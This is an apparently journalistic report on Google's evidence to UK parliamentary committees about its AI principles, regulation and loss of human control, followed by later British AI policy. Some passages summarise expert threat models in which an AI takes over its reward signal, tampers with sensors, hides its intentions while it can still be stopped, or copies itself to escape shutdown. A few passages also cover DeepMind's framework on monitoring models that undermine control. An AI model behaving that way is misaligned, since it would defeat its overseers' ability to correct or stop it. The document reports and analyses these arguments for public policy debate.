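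Two more researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned in October 2026. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and knew little about them. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report, Google replied that it reviewed all such contracts through a consistent process that included complying with its AI Principles. This assurance is weaker than it would have been in 2023 because the principles no longer rule out any particular use.

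### What Parliament asked Google in 2026

Parliament had a chance to ask about the missing exclusions on 21 January 2026, when Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and members of the House of Lords. (The transcript is headed 2025, but the committee's notice, Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Google questioned on AI responsibilities and human rights impacts* (2026), confirms that the year was 2026.) Google had rewritten its principles almost a year earlier and was already supplying the Pentagon, although the classified agreement came three months later.

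Walden brought up the change herself in her first answer, saying Google had introduced its principles in 2018 and "created updated principles that we rolled out last year" (Q64). She listed the three new themes but, like Google's post, did not say what the company had removed, and no member asked. The questions in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) covered false answers from chatbots, children's safety, bias, legal responsibility and the risk of human extinction, but nobody mentioned weapons, state surveillance or military contracts.

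Lord Murray of Blidworth came closest when he asked for the three main human rights risks from AI and what guardrails Google had against them (Q69). Walden said the rights most often at stake were freedom of expression, privacy and non-discrimination. The guardrails she described were filtering data, testing models and assessing risks before launch, whereas Gennai had used the word in 2023 for things Google would not do at all.

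Votes in the Commons interrupted the session repeatedly, and at one point too few members were left for it to continue. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee that had questioned Gennai, attended as a guest and used her time to ask whether a chatbot would tell her the truth (Q71). The chair said the committee would write to Walden about several subjects it had not reached, including superintelligence and people's right to opt out of AI, but he did not mention the exclusions. The committee questioned Meta, Microsoft and the government's AI minister on 25 February, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which lists no further session with Google.

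## What did Gennai say about regulation and about AI escaping human control?

Gennai supported the UK government's plan for existing regulators to apply shared principles to AI in their own fields. She also wanted Britain to use international standards instead of writing its own. When Katherine Fletcher asked about AI that nobody could switch off, Gennai said she did not really share the worry because people set an AI system's goals. A month earlier, two Oxford researchers had explained to the committee how a system could become dangerous while pursuing a goal people had set. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has since made plans for that possibility.

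### The policy paper and the white paper

The government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, five weeks after the hearing. The witnesses could therefore comment only on an earlier policy paper from July 2022, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, based its written evidence to the inquiry on its response to that paper.

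In the 2022 paper, the government proposed six principles covering safety, security, transparency, fairness, legal responsibility and ways to challenge a decision. Regulators would work out what these meant in their own sectors, and there would be no new AI law at first. The government named two features of AI, adaptiveness and autonomy, instead of defining it strictly. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told the Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023 that this seemed about right. But he warned that companies might try to get around any rules by having a "human dummy" rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions (Q1).

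The white paper kept the same plan with five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The government would set up central functions to monitor risks and support regulators, some of which had little expertise in AI. It expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report.

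### Gennai's case for using existing law

Fletcher invited the companies to say on the record whether the government's regulation and plans met their expectations (Q140). Gennai agreed with a "multisectoral and principles-based approach" and said a lot of law already applied to AI, such as privacy and discrimination law. She said Google's AI Principles were closely aligned with those laws.

Fletcher had compared simple and advanced AI to a Model T Ford and a Bugatti Veyron. Gennai replied that the question should be what the car is allowed to do, not how it does it, because AI is "just the underlying technology". On this view, a bank that refuses loans to people because of their race breaks the same law whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision.

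Gennai made a partial exception for explainability and accountability, which she said were different because AI is more complex than "a hardcoded line of text". This exception matters more than her brief mention suggests, because an applicant will struggle to prove discrimination if the bank cannot explain why its software refused the loan. A regulator investigating the complaint would have to look at how the software works. Google's own reviewers also did this when they tested models as well as finished products.

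Regulating by use also leaves a gap in the oversight of general-purpose models. A financial regulator can deal with a bank's use of a chatbot, and a medical regulator with a hospital's, but neither is responsible for the underlying model, and Gennai did not say who should be.

Dawn Butler asked how Parliament could legislate for enough care (Q126). Gennai described Google's own practices, such as model cards, but did not say whether the law should require them. Butler later suggested that self-regulation had failed with social media (Q129), but Milward answered and Gennai did not comment.

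### International standards instead of British ones

Stephen Metcalfe ended the session by asking which countries Britain should learn from, and what one thing each witness wanted from the government (Q143). Gennai recommended three international bodies instead of a country: ISO, the IEEE (an engineers' association that writes technical standards) and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that has agreed its own AI principles. She said they had already brought together many views on fairness and accountability, so the UK did not need to "start from scratch".

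Common standards would suit a company that sells the same products around the world, and could save British regulators from repeating work. But standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and Gennai did not say whether the UK should make any compulsory.

The British Standards Institution told the inquiry that standards offered "a business and consumer friendly alternative to regulation", according to the Science and Technology Committee's final report of May 2024. The European Union chose both, with an AI Act that imposes legal duties and leaves much of the technical detail to standards that industry helps to write. Gennai's advice to use international standards therefore does not settle whether Britain needs an AI law.

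### Milward, Joseph and the written evidence

Milward was much more forthright, saying he would look to the EU "for a model of how not to do it". He had argued earlier that its plans would stifle innovation without solving the intended problems (Q134). The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, sorted uses of AI by risk, banned a few and put extra duties on others. Milward wanted Britain to keep its existing approach, and complained that international investors increasingly saw the country as a tough place to be regulated.

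Milward also offered a British model, the inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. He said its principles had lasted because they did not try to solve specific technical problems (Q135). The example supports his case less than he implied, since Warnock's work led to an Act of Parliament and a dedicated regulator.

Joseph thought Singapore and "some elements of the EU" were worth studying. He supported the government's plans "for now" but wanted regulators to gain more technical skills. His main request was for help in developing British large language models. Without them, he said, the country would have handed over control to the big technology companies "in a very significant way" (Q143). Representatives of two of those companies were on the panel with him. Gennai made no separate request of the government and repeated her support for a principles-based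 approach.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted Google's view, from its written submission to the inquiry, that AI was too important to leave unregulated and "too important not to regulate well". That slogan would suit almost any policy except no regulation. Google also supported the government's plans to help shape global norms, which fits Gennai's evidence.

DeepMind, which merged with Google's main AI research group two months after the hearing, made a more specific proposal in a separate submission. It wanted responsibility divided along the supply chain according to which part was most likely to cause harm and what each company could practically do about it. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool from a start-up that built it on a Google model. If a hidden fault in the model causes harm, only Google may be able to fix it. But if the harm comes from using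 the tool on patients it was never tested for, the hospital is better placed to prevent it.

This would put some duties on the developer as well as the user, so it goes further than Gennai's distinction between what AI does and how it works. It could also lead to long arguments about which company was able to prevent what.

### The warning from Cohen and Osborne

Fletcher's question about control came from the inquiry's first session in January. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, had told the Science and Technology Committee that AI far more capable than people "could kill everyone" (Q28).

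Cohen compared training AI to training an animal with treats. A dog learns to do what its owner wants because that is how it gets the treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it no longer needs to obey. A bear in the woods would probably take the bag of treats by force. He said an AI system trained to seek positive feedback would behave well only until it could take over the process that delivered the feedback. Its algorithm would then favour doing so, and it would use as much energy as possible to protect its supply of feedback, leaving none for people.

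Osborne described a related problem, in which AI pursues "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want" (Q10). He told a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them.

Metcalfe thought the scenario unrealistic and asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that today they could, but said a much cleverer system would avoid raising suspicion while it could still be stopped, and might copy itself to a computer nobody knew about (Q35). He said extensive testing would not help much either (Q36), which is a serious objection to relying on the kind of testing Gennai's team did.

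Cohen wanted rules aimed at "long-term-planning artificial agents" that learn a model of the world, and thought systems that only make predictions or imitate people were much safer (Q30). Regulators could control how companies designed such agents without having to understand everything inside them. He said there was a small chance of something like this within five years, but that it might not come for another 60 (Q51).

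### Gennai's answer to Fletcher

Metcalfe first raised the subject on 22 February, when he asked what the companies were doing about an AI system that might decide people were the problem and remove them from the loop (Q135). Gennai recommended a principles-based approach, advice from outside groups such as human rights organisations and futurists, and exercises in which staff imagine future scenarios and check whether events are heading towards them. These may help a company notice a danger early, but she did not explain what it should do then.

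Fletcher then asked about long-term planning systems (Q141). She said a system given a mission such as stopping climate change might decide to remove all the cows from the planet, or all the humans. She asked whether companies should switch on such a system only if they could make it aware of threats to its own existence, or could turn it off without "pulling every server out of the wall".

Milward said he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was and that Microsoft was not developing one. Gennai said that AI does not decide for itself where it is going, because "humans set the objective function", the measure of success that the system is built to maximise. She added that people also choose its data, test it and monitor it, so she would "maybe not share the same concern that it could get out of control". She did not say whether Google was developing long-term planning algorithms.

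Gennai was right that people set the objective function, but Cohen and Osborne had assumed the same thing. Suppose engineers score a farming system only on how much methane it prevents, and that changing the cows' feed prevents 30% of the methane while killing the cows prevents all of it. Because the score gives no value to living cows, a system that maximises it will choose to kill them, even though the engineers who set the goal did not choose that result.

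They could add a penalty for killing cows, but they would then have to think of every other harmful shortcut. Even if they managed that, Cohen's argument would still apply, because the system learns from a signal that stands for success, such as a methane reading, and a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the sensor.

Her point about monitoring is a better reply, since people who notice a problem can correct the goal or stop the system. It was a reasonable answer for the products Google sold in early 2023, but it works less well for the systems Fletcher asked about, which might be clever enough to hide what they were doing. Joseph, who also relied on people checking the results, had just admitted that "we do not fully understand how some models develop" (Q139).

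Gennai ended by saying that an AI system would only escape control if a person had "decided to design" it that way. Her job involved looking for harm that product teams had not intended, so it is odd that she did not allow for an unintended loss of control.

Her answer also depends on the companies making careful decisions. In January Osborne had told MPs that Google had said publicly it was willing to "recalibrate" the risk it took in releasing AI, because of competition from OpenAI (Q24), but nobody asked Gennai about that.

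### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company tests its models for signs of approaching a threshold and plans its response. The first version mainly covered misuse by people, for example in cyberattacks. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added an approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control, including automated monitoring of their reasoning.

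The third version, published in September 2025, covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. That is very close to what Fletcher described. The framework is meant to prepare for future risks, so it does not prove that Google has built such a model. But Google now plans for a danger that its head of responsible innovation played down in Parliament two and a half years earlier.

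The framework is Google DeepMind's own policy, and the company can revise it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers made voluntary commitments to identify and manage severe risks and to be suitably open about how they did so. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Google had kept these commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card came out late. The science minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with developers (Clark, 2025, *Google*).

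### How the committee used Gennai's evidence

Besides Gennai's remarks on the history of AI, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted her support for a principles-based approach in its interim report of August 2023. It put the quotation in a passage about reactions to the white paper, under the heading "A UK-specific approach". She had said this five weeks before the white paper came out, in answer to Metcalfe's question about AI removing people from the loop. Her answer to Fletcher shows that she supported the general policy, but the committee presented her comment as a response to a document she could not have read. Her recommendation in the same session that Britain use international standards also fits poorly with that heading.

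The committee did not quote Gennai's answer on control. It came close to her view when it wrote that AI was like other technologies, in that "humans instruct a model or tool". But it also listed the possible threat to human life among 12 challenges for the government, quoting Osborne and Cohen. The government had called such risks "high impact but low probability" in its white paper.

The committee wanted to go further on legislation than Gennai had suggested. It called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session starting that November, because otherwise a law was unlikely before late 2025 and the EU's rules might become the standard by default. It wanted the bill to include at least the duty on regulators that the government had already proposed. Such a bill would have given legal force to the approach Gennai supported.

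In its reply of 16 November 2023, published by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the government refused to legislate yet, saying it wanted to learn more about the technology first. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, told the committee the following month that every government would have to legislate "eventually".

In its final report, in May 2024, the Science and Technology Committee asked for less than before. It said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if existing powers and voluntary promises proved insufficient. The report again quoted Milward's attack on the EU, but did not cite Gennai in its chapters on legislation, regulators and international policy.

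Two of the committee's conclusions still bear on her evidence. It warned that a "human in the loop" might be "unequal to the power and complexity of the AI model", which weakens the assurance she gave Fletcher. It also found that existing regulators, on whom her approach depended, were short of money. The government had promised them £10 million for AI work. If 14 regulators shared that equally, each would get a sum equal to about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

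### British policy and Google's position by late 2026

Google's position has remained close to the government's. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2024) said that Google DeepMind had endorsed the government's approach. Google's policy recommendations, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, include a section on "Pro-Innovation Regulatory Frameworks", which echoes the title of the white paper.

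The company has also cooperated with government testing. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have let the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, test a model before release. Google DeepMind later signed a partnership with the science department. Lloyd (2025) described it as "non-binding" in *Google*, a minister's written answer. In a further answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2026) said the company would share more technical information with the institute about the capabilities of advanced AI. This cooperation gives the government expertise it would otherwise lack, but it depends on Google remaining willing to take part.

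The government's view of control has moved further from Gennai's. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

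Britain still has no dedicated AI law. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Gennai also wanted Britain to look abroad before writing its own rules, but she meant technical standards, while Burnham is seeking an agreement between governments.
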